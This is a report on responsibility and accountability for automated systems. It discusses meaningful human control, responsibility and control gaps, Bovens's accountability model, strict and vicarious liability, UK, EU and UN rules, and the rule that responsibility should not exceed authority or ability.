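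The supervised car shows how the two conditions differ. At first the driver is watching an empty motorway. If a person walked into the lane and the car failed to detect them, she would brake, so the system of driver and car tracks the reason not to hit people. A minute later she is looking at her phone. The road is still empty and the car moves exactly as before, but tracking has failed, because if someone walked into the lane and the car failed to detect them, nothing would slow it down in time.

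Tracing may hold at both times. Suppose the driver knows that the car sometimes misses obstacles, and that people would blame her if it hit someone while she was texting. Then the car's behaviour traces to her. At 14:03 the car isn't under meaningful human control, because the other necessary condition fails, but if it hits someone she is plainly to blame. Someone can therefore be responsible even when meaningful human control is lost.

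Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car that illustrates a failure of tracing. It normally completes whole trips without help, and its maker stresses this in the advertising. The driver must supervise it constantly, but the car doesn't monitor whether she does. She may know that people will blame her for a crash but badly overestimate what the car can do. The engineers may know its limits precisely but assume that dealing with them is the driver's job. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military example, programmers know what a weapon can't do and commanders know that they will answer for using it, but nobody knows both. They think this is arguably a responsibility gap.

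I am less sure, because the condition also covers people who were *in a position* to understand. The engineers could have asked what an ordinary buyer would make of the advertisements. If they had the chance and didn't take it, they aren't innocent, and neither is a manager who kept them away from the marketing department. The gap is real only if everyone's ignorance was excusable, which is possible in a large organisation but would take an investigation to establish.

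Neither condition requires anybody to be near the machine. An engineer or a legislator may supply the reasons that a car tracks, and for most purposes the car should track the traffic rules rather than the driver's interpretation of them. Designers can also make tracking easier by changing the road. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists might be under meaningful human control on a lane that cyclists never use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify in advance where a system ought to operate, as well as where it can. They also want each person's responsibility to match that person's ability and authority.

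A system under meaningful human control can still do terrible things. Suppose a commander knows that an autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view, the weapon tracks her reasons, even though they are bad, and its actions can be traced to her. She is therefore fully to blame for the attack.

The weakest part of the account is the word "relevant", because whose reasons a system has to track, and how reliably, is a moral question. Two engineers could agree about every fact of a car's behaviour and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control, if one thinks it should give way to a pedestrian who crosses illegally and the other doesn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. Their conditions help identify what people disagree about, but they don't give engineers a number to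 test against.

### A gap in control instead

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that this is a contradiction. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.

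The argument depends on a principle that people can reasonably doubt, since a bankrupt woman arguably still has a reason to repay her friends even though she can't. It also depends on how a responsibility gap is defined. If the definition requires only that blame *seem* called for, there is no contradiction, though that impression may be an illusion.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's diagnosis of particular cases is more convincing. In some, nobody did anything blameworthy and the harm was an accident. In others, someone is indirectly to blame. A self-driving car may have no operator, but its crash may be due to an engineer's negligence two years earlier. This diagnosis amounts to rejecting premises 2 and 3 of Matthias's argument, if "control" includes indirect control. They suspect that people who report a responsibility gap have usually overlooked one of these two possibilities.

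They replace it with the *control gap*. An agent has one if its control falls short of the moral control that it should have or, if it can't respond to moral reasons, should imitate. They compare two drivers. One is drunk, and he has a control gap from the moment he starts the engine, even if he gets home without hitting anyone, because he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. The other is sober and has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. If she was driving carefully, the risk she posed was acceptable and she has no control gap, however terrible the accident. The people who design, build and regulate a machine must close any control gap it has. They may have to meet a stricter standard than human drivers do, since we forgive some weaknesses in people that we needn't forgive in a product.

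This is an improvement for anyone deciding whether to sell a machine, because they can look for a control gap before anyone gets hurt. But much of the dispute then becomes about which risks are acceptable. Suppose a soft bumper costing €5 would cut the robot dogs' injuries from four a year to one. Three of the four injuries are the company's fault if it ought to fit the bumper, but all four are accidents if it has no such obligation.

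### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has been too narrow in another way. Matthias wrote about blame, but they distinguish four responsibility gaps, because machines can also undermine other things that people call responsibility.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
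| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain her reasons to the people around her | A doctor who can't tell her patient why a program reached its diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to a public body | A contractor that won't disclose why its benefits software made mistakes |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and motivated to carry them out | A manager who sincerely thinks that the harm her product does is not her concern |

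A remedy for one gap may not help with another. Engineers who can reconstruct a program's reasoning a month after a crash can explain the crash, but that doesn't mean anyone could have foreseen it. Someone can also be to blame without any such explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough should have known better. This directly challenges premise 3, because she was aware of that uncertainty.

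They also deny that learning is the only source of the problem. Large bureaucracies have long produced bad results through many small contributions, none of them serious enough to deserve much blame. A car that involves a driver, a manufacturer, two software suppliers, a standards agency and a licensing authority can do the same, even if its software never changes.

A manager who neglects a duty without an excuse is to blame for what follows, so when there is a gap in active responsibility, there is often no culpability gap. Both gaps can exist together only if she has a good excuse for not seeing her duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention that a manager's education and business culture may have taught her to ignore such harms. Whether this excuses her is debatable, at least if others have been telling her about them for years.

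### Living with the gap, or refusing it

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept steps 1 to 5 for some cases but deny that the result is a serious problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for robots, provided the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable but object that this standard leaves too much to engineers, who may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect. For much the same reason, courts have become less willing to let the medical profession set its own standard in negligence cases. The objection applies equally to acceptable risk in the theory of control gaps.

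Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, accepts that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm they do, but rejects premise 6. He argues that armies should not use weapons that leave such gaps in responsibility. To show that blame is called for, he points out that a human who did the same thing would be charged with war crimes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that this is the wrong comparison, because a machine that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a small child, and nobody thinks blame is called for but missing when a small child does damage.

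This reply answers the claim that the machine's action deserves blame, but it doesn't fully answer Sparrow. If an army uses a machine that can't refuse an order in place of a soldier who could have, the victims lose someone who might have prevented the crime. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can say that the commanders who made the replacement are indirectly to blame, particularly if they did it to escape blame themselves. I think that is right, as long as the commanders knew or should have known what they were giving up.

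More recently, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective as it stands and should be replaced by two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The labels suggest a sensible division. If a court can't find out which of six companies made the mistake that led to a crash, the gap is in knowledge, and somebody may still be fully to blame. Such a case doesn't support premise 5, which is that nobody is responsible. Better records could help close that gap, but a machine that the wrong people control, or that nobody controls well enough, needs a different remedy.

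*Responsibility gaps and technology* connects part of this disagreement with a philosophical dispute, older than computers, over reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. On one view, a victim's resentment is itself some evidence that blame is called for, so a victim with nobody to resent is evidence of a gap. On the other, resentment is appropriate only when someone meets the conditions for blame, so her resentment is understandable but mistaken. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* starts from how victims can make sense of what has happened to them. Their feelings matter for policy on either view, because people who want someone to blame and can't find anyone may settle for a scapegoat.

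### No direct control, so nobody responsible

An operator who had no direct control of an automated machine at the time of an accident may still be to blame for an earlier choice. If she is innocent, someone else may be to blame. People overlook both possibilities when they conclude that nobody is responsible because the operator had no direct control, which is the fourth common confusion.

People can be responsible for harm they could no longer control when it happened. Flemisch and colleagues use the 300,000-year-old throwing spears from Schöningen in Germany as an early example of a tool that can get out of control, since the thrower can't influence a spear once it is in the air. But if she throws it into a crowd, she can't defend herself by saying that she had no control over it when it landed. The same is true of an owner who lets a vicious dog run loose, although the dog chooses whom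 to bite.

The argument is more tempting with computers because years and hundreds of people may separate a choice from its result. People also hand over direct control for good reasons, often to get *more* control over the result. A driver who lets the car brake for her in an emergency gives up control of the pedal and is more likely to stop in time. This is part of what van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, call a paradox of control, in which new technology lets people control more of the world and also creates risks they can hardly control.

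It would be just as wrong to assume that somebody must be to blame. An investigator has to ask whether each person involved made a choice that raised the risk, could have chosen differently, and knew or should have known what might follow. Sometimes nobody meets all three conditions. Suppose the motorway driver has her first seizure just as her carefully tested car encounters a kind of obstacle that no test had included, and the car hits and kills a man repairing the barrier. Nobody is to blame for his death. But the manufacturer now knows about the obstacle, and if it leaves the software unchanged, a second death of the same kind will result from that decision.

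## Accountability to courts, regulators and employers

The manufacturer may be to blame for the second death even if no one makes it explain why it left the software unchanged. Accountability requires another party with the standing to ask for an explanation and the means to act on it.

Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, writes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that French, Spanish, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and don't clearly separate it from "responsibility". Even in English, people often use "accountable" as general praise for an organisation that behaves well. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether a particular official is accountable to anyone.

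### Bovens's model

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor*, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a *forum*, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. For example, suppose smoke fills a US pilot's cockpit and she breaks a flight rule by taking the shortest route to a runway, through airspace that is closed to her. She may have to submit a written report afterwards.

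1. *Actor.* The pilot, whose conduct is in question. An actor can also be an organisation, such as her airline.
2. *Forum.* The aviation administration. Other forums include a manager, a journalist, a court and a parliament.
3. *Account.* She has to report what she did and justify it.
4. *Questions.* The administration can ask why she didn't radio first.
5. *Judgement.* It decides whether the emergency required her to enter the closed airspace.
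6. *Consequences.* It may close the case or take action against her licence.

A forum can hold an actor to account without being the actor's boss, as courts and professional associations do. The obligation to give an account can also be informal, as at a press conference, or self-imposed, as when a company volunteers for an audit.

The definition excludes some things that people call accountability. A carmaker that publishes its crash data is transparent, but no particular forum has to examine the data or has the power to make the company justify its conduct. Asking cyclists what they want before designing a sensor is consultation, because it comes before the conduct that the carmaker would have to account for.

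Some scholars think that accountability requires only reporting and debate. Bovens replies that without the *possibility* of consequences, the actor is only providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because some forums can't punish anyone and many judge favourably. An audit office, for example, can expose waste but usually has to rely on parliament to press the minister. The process can itself be a consequence. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism and corruption, had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, and Bovens writes that the publicity ruined her public image and career.

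One event can bring a person before several forums. Suppose a delivery driver in a company van glances at a message and hits a parked car. The police ask whether she broke the law. Her employer asks whether she broke its rule on phones, and may dismiss her even if the police do nothing. The insurer asks only whether the policy covers the damage.

Many employers use a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, explain that several people can be "responsible" because they share the work, but only one is "accountable", the person who can say yes or no. This report calls that power authority. The person who holds it is accountable in Bovens's sense only if somebody can question their decisions and do something about them.

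### Responsible without being accountable, and the reverse

A technician skips a brake inspection but signs the form. The brakes hold, and nobody ever checks the form. She failed in her duty and deserves blame, but no forum asks her to explain. Causal responsibility can be even further removed from accountability. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which two people meet and marry because a third didn't take the empty seat between them on a bus. The third person is causally responsible for the marriage, but nobody will ever demand an explanation.

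People can also be accountable for things that weren't their fault. A driver who has to explain a crash to the police is accountable to them even if they conclude that she couldn't have avoided it. Dubnick describes people, such as military commanders, who must answer because of their position, whatever they did themselves. A forum may even impose consequences while accepting that the actor did nothing wrong, as courts routinely do.

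*Vicarious liability* makes one person legally responsible for a wrong committed by another, usually an employer for an employee. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the driver of a horse-drawn bus pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and damaged it. His company had told its drivers in writing not to do this. The company still had to pay because he was doing the job it employed him to do, even though he did it badly.

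*Strict liability* is legal responsibility for damage without proof of fault. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired competent contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through old mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner hadn't been careless, but the House of Lords made him pay because he had collected something on his land that was dangerous if it escaped.

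Newer laws impose liability without fault for harm caused by machines. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is legally responsible for compensating the victim, although it never controlled the car. It can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defects, whether or not they were negligent. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

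### Paying for harm without fault

Robot dogs that occasionally run into children illustrate the case for strict liability. Suppose again that a company sells 20,000 of them, that they injure four children a year, and that a €5 bumper would prevent three of the injuries. Fitting every dog costs €100,000. If an average injury costs the family €50,000, a company that must pay for every injury saves €150,000 in the first year by fitting the bumpers, which is €50,000 more than they cost. It then has a reason to fit them even if nobody can agree whether it has a moral duty to.

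Making the company pay only for negligence would give it the same incentive if courts always knew which precautions were possible. But a family would have to discover that the bumper could have been fitted and then show that the company should have thought of it, without having the company's designs or test results. Strict liability also compensates the fourth child, whom the bumper would not have protected. And it gives the company a reason to ask whether it should sell fewer dogs, which courts rarely consider when they look for negligence.

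Making people pay for harm they couldn't reasonably have avoided seems unfair, but less so if the payment isn't a punishment. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that can follow from holding someone to account: correcting the error, compensating the victim, imposing a sanction, and preventing a recurrence. A court can order compensation without declaring that the company did wrong. Strict *criminal* liability is much harder to defend, because a conviction expresses blame.

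Strict liability may also keep useful machines off the market. Suppose replacing a fleet's human drivers with an automated system would cut its crashes from ten a year to four. The manufacturer would have to pay for the four crashes but would earn nothing for preventing the other six unless customers paid extra for safety, so it might decide not to sell the system.

The incentive works only on someone who can do something about the harm. An operator who has to pay for failures she can't prevent has no precaution to take, and she may leave the job or become cautious in unhelpful ways. Cranefield and Oren cite March and Olsen's observation that people who know they may have to answer for their actions grow warier of change and take fewer risks. These arguments support making manufacturers pay, because they choose what to sell and can insure against the cost, but not making an operator pay when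 she can do neither.

The case for vicarious liability is similar. An employer chooses its staff, trains them, sets their deadlines and profits from their work, so it can often reduce the harm they do, even if it did nothing wrong in a particular case. But it can't prevent all harm, and a company that must pay for every mistake has a reason to watch its staff constantly, so courts set limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had published his colleagues' payroll data out of spite towards the company.

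### Machines that give accounts

Engineers usually treat a machine as something that people must account for. Cranefield and Oren propose building software agents that themselves demand accounts and give them to people or other agents.

In their fictional example, a human operator oversees a team of robots helping after an earthquake. A robot delivering medical supplies takes a longer route to keep out of a rescue robot's way, meets an obstacle that isn't on its map, and arrives several hours late. The wounded get much worse. The operator asks for an account, and the delivery robot returns its planned path. She asks why it didn't take the direct route, and then why it didn't request a new aerial survey. Its rules allowed such a request only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old.

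Nobody had broken a rule, so the operator changes the rule by lowering the limit to one hour. She also postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. A few days later several of them stop working. Her supervisor investigates and finds that she didn't ask a technician what postponing the maintenance would do. From then on, operators have to consult a technician before postponing maintenance.

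For an agent to do this, Cranefield and Oren want it to record its actions along with the relevant facts at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the result. It would then have to select what the person asking needs, since few people can read a complete log, and answer "why" and "what if" questions. An agent that demands accounts has to judge when asking is worth the trouble. For example, if a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes and the trip takes 25, the passenger has nothing to complain about. If it takes 31 minutes, a complaint may be justified but is hardly worth making unless the passenger missed an expensive flight.

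Unforeseen events are harder to handle. Some failures are bad luck, but an agent shouldn't be able to excuse every failure that way. People deal with this by agreeing on acceptable risks. A council may build drains for the worst storm in 20 years and, after the worst storm in 100 years, defend itself by showing that other councils build to the same standard. Cranefield and Oren don't claim to know how a program could represent such a standard, and their article sets out research problems without reporting a working system.

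The main objection to holding a machine accountable is that it can't bear consequences. Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, a study of research on AI in universities, points out that a system can't lose professional standing or correct what it taught a student wrongly. It also has no money to compensate anyone. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a robot that explains itself but has nothing at stake is only providing information.

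Cranefield and Oren could reply that a consequence doesn't have to hurt the actor. Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decisions as a consequence, and the operator does change what the robots may do. Cranefield and Oren also expect a rational agent to put more effort into a goal if it would be sanctioned for failing. A designer could produce this effect by programming a numerical penalty into the agent. That might make the agent more careful, which is one purpose of accountability, but it would do nothing for injured people, who need help or compensation and may want someone to recognise that they were wronged.

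In the earthquake story, a person decides what counts as a failure, and the operator has to answer to her supervisor. The robots supply an account, which is very useful if it is accurate. Calling them accountable would be misleading if it encouraged people to think that nobody else had to be. States discussing autonomous weapons have considered the same danger. *Box V* (2026), a statement to the negotiators by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, welcomed a line in the negotiating draft that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

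### Four sets of rules

Lawmakers have to decide what to attach to the human who works with a machine, and they have made very different choices.

Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations has for decades given the pilot in command direct responsibility and final authority. It makes no exception for a machine that the pilot doesn't understand or can't overpower. The Boeing 737 MAX captains had this kind of authority, but it did not help them find out what was pushing the nose down.

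The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes nearly the opposite approach. It creates the role of *user-in-charge*, someone who is in a position to control an automated car but isn't controlling it. While an approved self-driving feature is engaged, she has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives. If it runs a red light, she commits no offence. The company behind the system answers to a regulator, which can fine it or withdraw its approval. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, and she is responsible for things like insurance and the condition of the car. If the car asks her to take over, her immunity ends after a set period, whether or not she has responded.

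The Act would not protect the driver in the supervised motorway car, because a feature qualifies only if it can drive safely without anyone monitoring it. In June 2025 the government brought forward some pilot schemes and said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

The EU's AI Act deals more with whether human overseers can do their job. Its oversight requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include programs that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

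The bank employee whose manager expects 60 loan approvals an hour is a good test of these articles. She has the competence and the formal authority, and the bank could train her and still give her only a minute per loan. Whether that breaks Article 26 depends on how regulators and courts interpret "necessary support", and they ought to count time as support. Either way, the duty belongs to the bank. The regulator can fine the bank, while the employee answers to the manager who set the target.

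These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Of the four, only the UN weapons talks, held under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, directly call for control. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the group of government experts conducting the talks, describes the weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control".

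The wording changed before the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records the chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarising the report. By his summary, it requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people are to exercise them. It also requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Austria complained that a few delegations had insisted on major last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide its form.

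The report names both control and judgement, and governments have disagreed about which of the two to require. A US directive of 2012 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the United States avoided "control" because it might suggest that a person must direct the weapon at every moment. A person can have one without the other. A commander may judge carefully where and when to launch a weapon but have no influence over what it then hits. Someone who approves every strike without thinking can stop any of them but isn't using judgement. A rule that requires both is harder to satisfy with a mere formality.

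The report is not yet binding. On 21 November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In the meantime, the existing law of armed conflict binds states and individuals. In den Bosch told Reuters that governments disagree about whether this leaves an accountability gap.

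| Rules | The human | What they attach to her | Who else answers | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flight rules, 91.3 | Pilot in command | Direct responsibility, final authority, a report on request | Nobody, under this section | Now |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | User-in-charge | Immunity for the car's driving; a duty to take over when asked | The company behind the system | Second half of 2027, as planned in 2025 |
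| EU AI Act, 14 and 26 | Overseer | Competence, training, authority and support | The provider and the organisation using the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| UN weapons report | People who use the weapon | Control and judgement | States | No binding date |

### Naming someone does not put her in control

When an organisation worries about an automated system, it often appoints someone to be accountable for it. The appointment gives her a reason to prevent harm, since she will have to answer for any the system does, but it doesn't by itself give her the ability to prevent it. The fifth common confusion is to suppose that making someone accountable for a system gives her control of it.

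Stop Killer Robots (2026) told delegates at the weapons talks that meaningful accountability is possible only if there is meaningful human control. Courts do hold people accountable for things they didn't control, as in the mill owner's case, so the slogan is more plausible as a claim that accountability is unfair or useless without control. On that reading, a government that names an accountable commander still has to show that she has control. Taken literally, the slogan could encourage the mistake of treating her accountability as proof that somebody controlled the weapon.

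*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how someone with full authority can lack the knowledge that control requires. Suppose a hospital group is considering a program that identifies urgent cases. An analyst writes that the program missed 2% of them in a trial where nurses checked every result, and that nobody has tested it without the nurses. An AI system shortens this to "2% missed in a trial with nurse support". A manager's briefing then says that the program finds 98% of urgent cases. The executive approves it for use at night, when no nurses are available to check the results.

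Each statement was accurate as far as it went, and each person did a reasonable job, but the most important condition had disappeared by the time the executive read the briefing. Hill calls this loss *qualification attrition*. It leaves a gap between what the executive would need to know to approve the program responsibly and what she can learn from the material she has. Managers were leaving out inconvenient conditions long before computers could, and Hill offers a theory without measurements, so it is unclear how common such gaps are or how much AI adds to them.

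The executive may still be to blame if she could have asked about the conditions of the trial but didn't. Having to answer for the decision gives her a reason to ask. Accountability therefore tends to increase control when the person learns of her role early, can see the evidence, and can delay or stop the system. If the group appoints her the day after the program goes live, without access to the evidence or the power to stop the program, it can dismiss her if something goes wrong, but her appointment doesn't make patients safer.

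People fall into this confusion more easily when they write about responsibility without saying whose it is. Poudyal examined the titles and abstracts of 366 publications on generative AI in higher education, dated from November 2022 to August 2026. "Responsible AI" or "responsible GenAI" appeared 83 times and "responsible use" 66 times. These phrases could refer to safe design by the company, careful purchasing by the university, or honest work by the student. The only sentence that explicitly connected AI with accountability was a statement that AI is not accountable.

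Poudyal also collected 166 expressions of obligation, such as "must" and "accountable for", and checked who had each obligation. In 33 of them, nobody was specified, as in "guidance is required". In another 30, the obligation fell on something like a policy or a curriculum rather than on the people who write or apply it. Students had six of the obligations, and the companies that make the systems had two. Poudyal concludes that much of this literature groups verification, disclosure and governance under broad labels.

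The study is good evidence that these authors use the words loosely, but weaker evidence about what they believe, because abstracts are short and they may specify who must do what in the full articles. Poudyal worked alone, and no second researcher checked the coding. A computer search for actors followed closely by certain verbs found 447 such pairs for AI, of which 352 described actions and none described responsibility. The lack of responsibility pairs for AI is less informative than it looks, because the search found only four among the 979 pairs for all actors. If those four were distributed at random, AI would have none of them about 9% of the time.

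Loose wording does practical damage when a university turns it into policy. Suppose a policy requires AI use to be "verified" and makes the lecturer accountable for it. She may have 200 essays to mark in a week, a detection program she can't check, and no say in which AI tools the university buys. If a student successfully appeals against a false accusation of cheating, the university can discipline the lecturer under its policy, although the policy gave her no way of finding out that the accusation was false.

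## Rules for keeping ability, authority and responsibility in proportion

The university's policy gave the lecturer a duty she had no means of carrying out. Its writers could have caught this in advance by comparing what she must do with what she may do and what she can do. Flemisch and colleagues built their 2024 model on Flemisch's simpler 2012 model, which provides two rules for this comparison.

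### Enabling, permitting and motivating control

The 2012 model connects ability, authority, responsibility and control. Ability enables control and authority permits it, but a driver who is able and allowed to brake still has to press the pedal. Her responsibility gives her a reason to press it, and other people later judge what she did against that duty.

Responsibility motivates a person only if she feels it. The model therefore separates the responsibility she feels from the responsibility that others assign to her and judge her by. A driver who expects the car to brake may feel no duty to brake herself, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

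The two rules are:

1. Authority should not exceed ability.
2. Responsibility should not exceed authority.

Authority should not exceed ability, because someone who is allowed to do a thing she can't do well may do it badly. It is also unfair for responsibility to exceed authority, because a person whose duty goes beyond her permissions must either break a rule or fail in her duty. This is one form of the double bind that accident researchers had already described. Together, the two rules imply that responsibility should not exceed ability either.

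The 2012 model adds that whoever had more control should carry more of the responsibility. Its extreme case of a badly proportioned system is one in which the machine does the whole task while the human keeps all the responsibility. The two rules alone would not rule this out, because they allow a human who is able and permitted to do the whole task by hand to have a duty over all of it, even when the machine does all the work.

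### Tasks instead of a percentage

Engineers often describe shared control with a single number, as when a car does 80% of the driving. Checking the rules with such numbers can give the wrong result. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and an operator is able to do tasks 1 to 7 but has permission to do tasks 5 to 10. Her authority exceeds her ability because she is allowed to do tasks 8, 9 and 10, which she can't do. The percentages don't show this, since she is able to do 70% of the job and has permission to do only 60%.

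It is clearer to state the rules as relations between sets of tasks, for one person at one time:

responsible for ⊆ permitted ⊆ able

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. When the rules are written this way, each violation is a particular task, so the designer can remove the duty or the permission, or give the person what she needs to do the task.

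*Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) simulates three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport and divides the work into eight functions, such as speed control and lateral control. It combines five ways of assigning the functions to the flight crew or the air traffic controller with five ways of deciding who answers for the outcomes, which makes 25 combinations. The paper uses "authority" to mean being assigned to carry out a function, so its mismatches are functions that one party carries out and another answers for.

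In one combination, the crews carry out speed control but the controller answers for it. The other seven of the eight functions match, which is 88% agreement, but the controller still has three periods of heavy monitoring because she has to check what the crews are doing. Across all 25 combinations, the total demand on each party depended more on what it answered for than on what it carried out.

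Before anyone builds the system, the simulation can predict when mismatches would add monitoring work and who would have to do it. It can't confirm that mismatches cause monitoring, because its program adds a monitoring action whenever it detects a mismatch. The simulated people also never make mistakes or respond late. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* includes such mismatches among eight issues that researchers can measure in models, in realistic simulations with people, or in real operations.

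Ijtsma and colleagues don't think the person who does a task must always be the one who answers for it. The set form shows how separating the two can be sound. The controller's duty is to make sure the speed is right, not to set it. She therefore needs to be able to see the speed in time and to have permission to order a change.

### The motorway driver, line by line

The table applies the rules to the driver in the supervised car, travelling at 30 m/s and watching the road.

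| Task | Able? | Permitted? | Responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the road | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop for an obstacle that appears 100 metres ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop for an obstacle that appears 60 metres ahead | No | Yes | Depends on how the duty is worded |
| Cross a solid line to pass a slow lorry | Yes | No | No |
| Correct the car's software | No | No | No |

The first two rows satisfy both rules. So do the last two, because the rules allow a person to have the ability to do things she has no authority to do.

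In the third row, the driver would need 86 metres to stop even when attentive, so her permission to stop within 60 metres goes beyond her ability. This does no harm, since nobody can misuse a permission to do the impossible. The harm arises if the manual also requires her to prevent every collision, which no driver could do. She could comply if it instead required her to supervise the car and brake as soon as she saw a hazard.

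A minute later she is looking at her phone and would need 131 metres. The second row now reads "No, Yes, Yes". The arrangement no longer satisfies the rules, even though the manual and the law haven't changed.

The car trivially satisfies the rule on responsibility, because it has no responsibilities and the empty set is a subset of every set. The rules also apply to one person at a time, so they can't reveal a task that nobody has a duty to do. For instance, if a car doesn't monitor its driver, it may be nobody's job to notice that she has fallen asleep. A designer has to check separately that somebody is responsible for each task that safety depends on.

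These two checks can conflict. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) states four axioms for legitimate accountability. One limits each party's responsibility to what that party could foresee, and another requires people to allocate all the responsibility for every type of outcome. If foresight limits the shares of the three people involved in a system to 30%, 20% and 10%, they can take on at most 60% between them, so no allocation can satisfy both axioms.

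The requirement to allocate everything should not apply to blame, because some harms are accidents. It is much more reasonable for duties that people assign beforehand. If nobody can do a task that safety depends on, an organisation can decide not to run the system instead of leaving the duty unassigned or giving it to someone who will fail.

### A diagram and an accepted inconsistency

The 2012 model comes with a diagram for checking a design by eye. A horizontal scale runs from manual control to full automation, and each point is a way of dividing control. One bar shows which divisions the human can handle, and another shows the same for the machine. If the machine always needs the human to do at least a fifth of the work, its bar stops short of full automation.

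Small boxes on the scale mark the divisions the designers permit, which correspond to the car's modes. Arrows show who may move from one box to another, and a dashed arrow means the human or machine may only propose the move. The letter C marks where control is supposed to be, vertical lines mark where it actually is, and the letter R marks how responsibility is divided. If a box extends past the end of a bar, the design breaks the rule on authority.

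The diagram's scale shows only shares of control, so, like a percentage, it doesn't show the total amount. It works best for showing one situation at a glance. The position of R is especially rough. Courts may later divide a penalty 20 to 80, but people usually describe duties in words beforehand. For example, the developers have to make the machine behave as the technical standards require, and the operator has to use it as the manual describes.

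HAVEit's experimental cars follow the rules because their authority shrinks along with their ability. When a sensor fails or conditions get worse, the bar for the car's ability gets shorter, and the driver can no longer choose the mode in which the car does nearly all the driving. She can switch only between the other two modes.

HAVEit's emergency mode breaks the rule on authority. The driver's bar on the diagram shrinks because she can't react in time, but the arrow showing that she can take back control remains. The designers accepted this inconsistency because the law required an override.

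Whether this is unfair to her depends on her duties. The rules allow a permission without a matching duty, so the designers could keep the override while the manufacturer's manual and the law did not require her to use it in those few seconds. If a court instead blames her because she could have overridden the car, she is worse off for having an override that gave her no useful control.

### A design property for AI systems

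Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the rules into one of their four properties of systems under meaningful human control. The relevant people and AI agents must have the ability and authority to control the system, so that people can act on their responsibility. These people need realistic ways to overrule the machine, such as correcting its actions, giving it new goals or reassigning part of the task.

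Unlike the 2012 rules, this property reserves responsibility for humans. An AI agent can have ability and authority, but designers have to connect both to the duties of particular people, such as engineers, managers and users. When R moves towards the machine on the diagram, responsibility has to move to people behind the machine. If nobody can name those people, there is a gap in responsibility that the diagram doesn't show.

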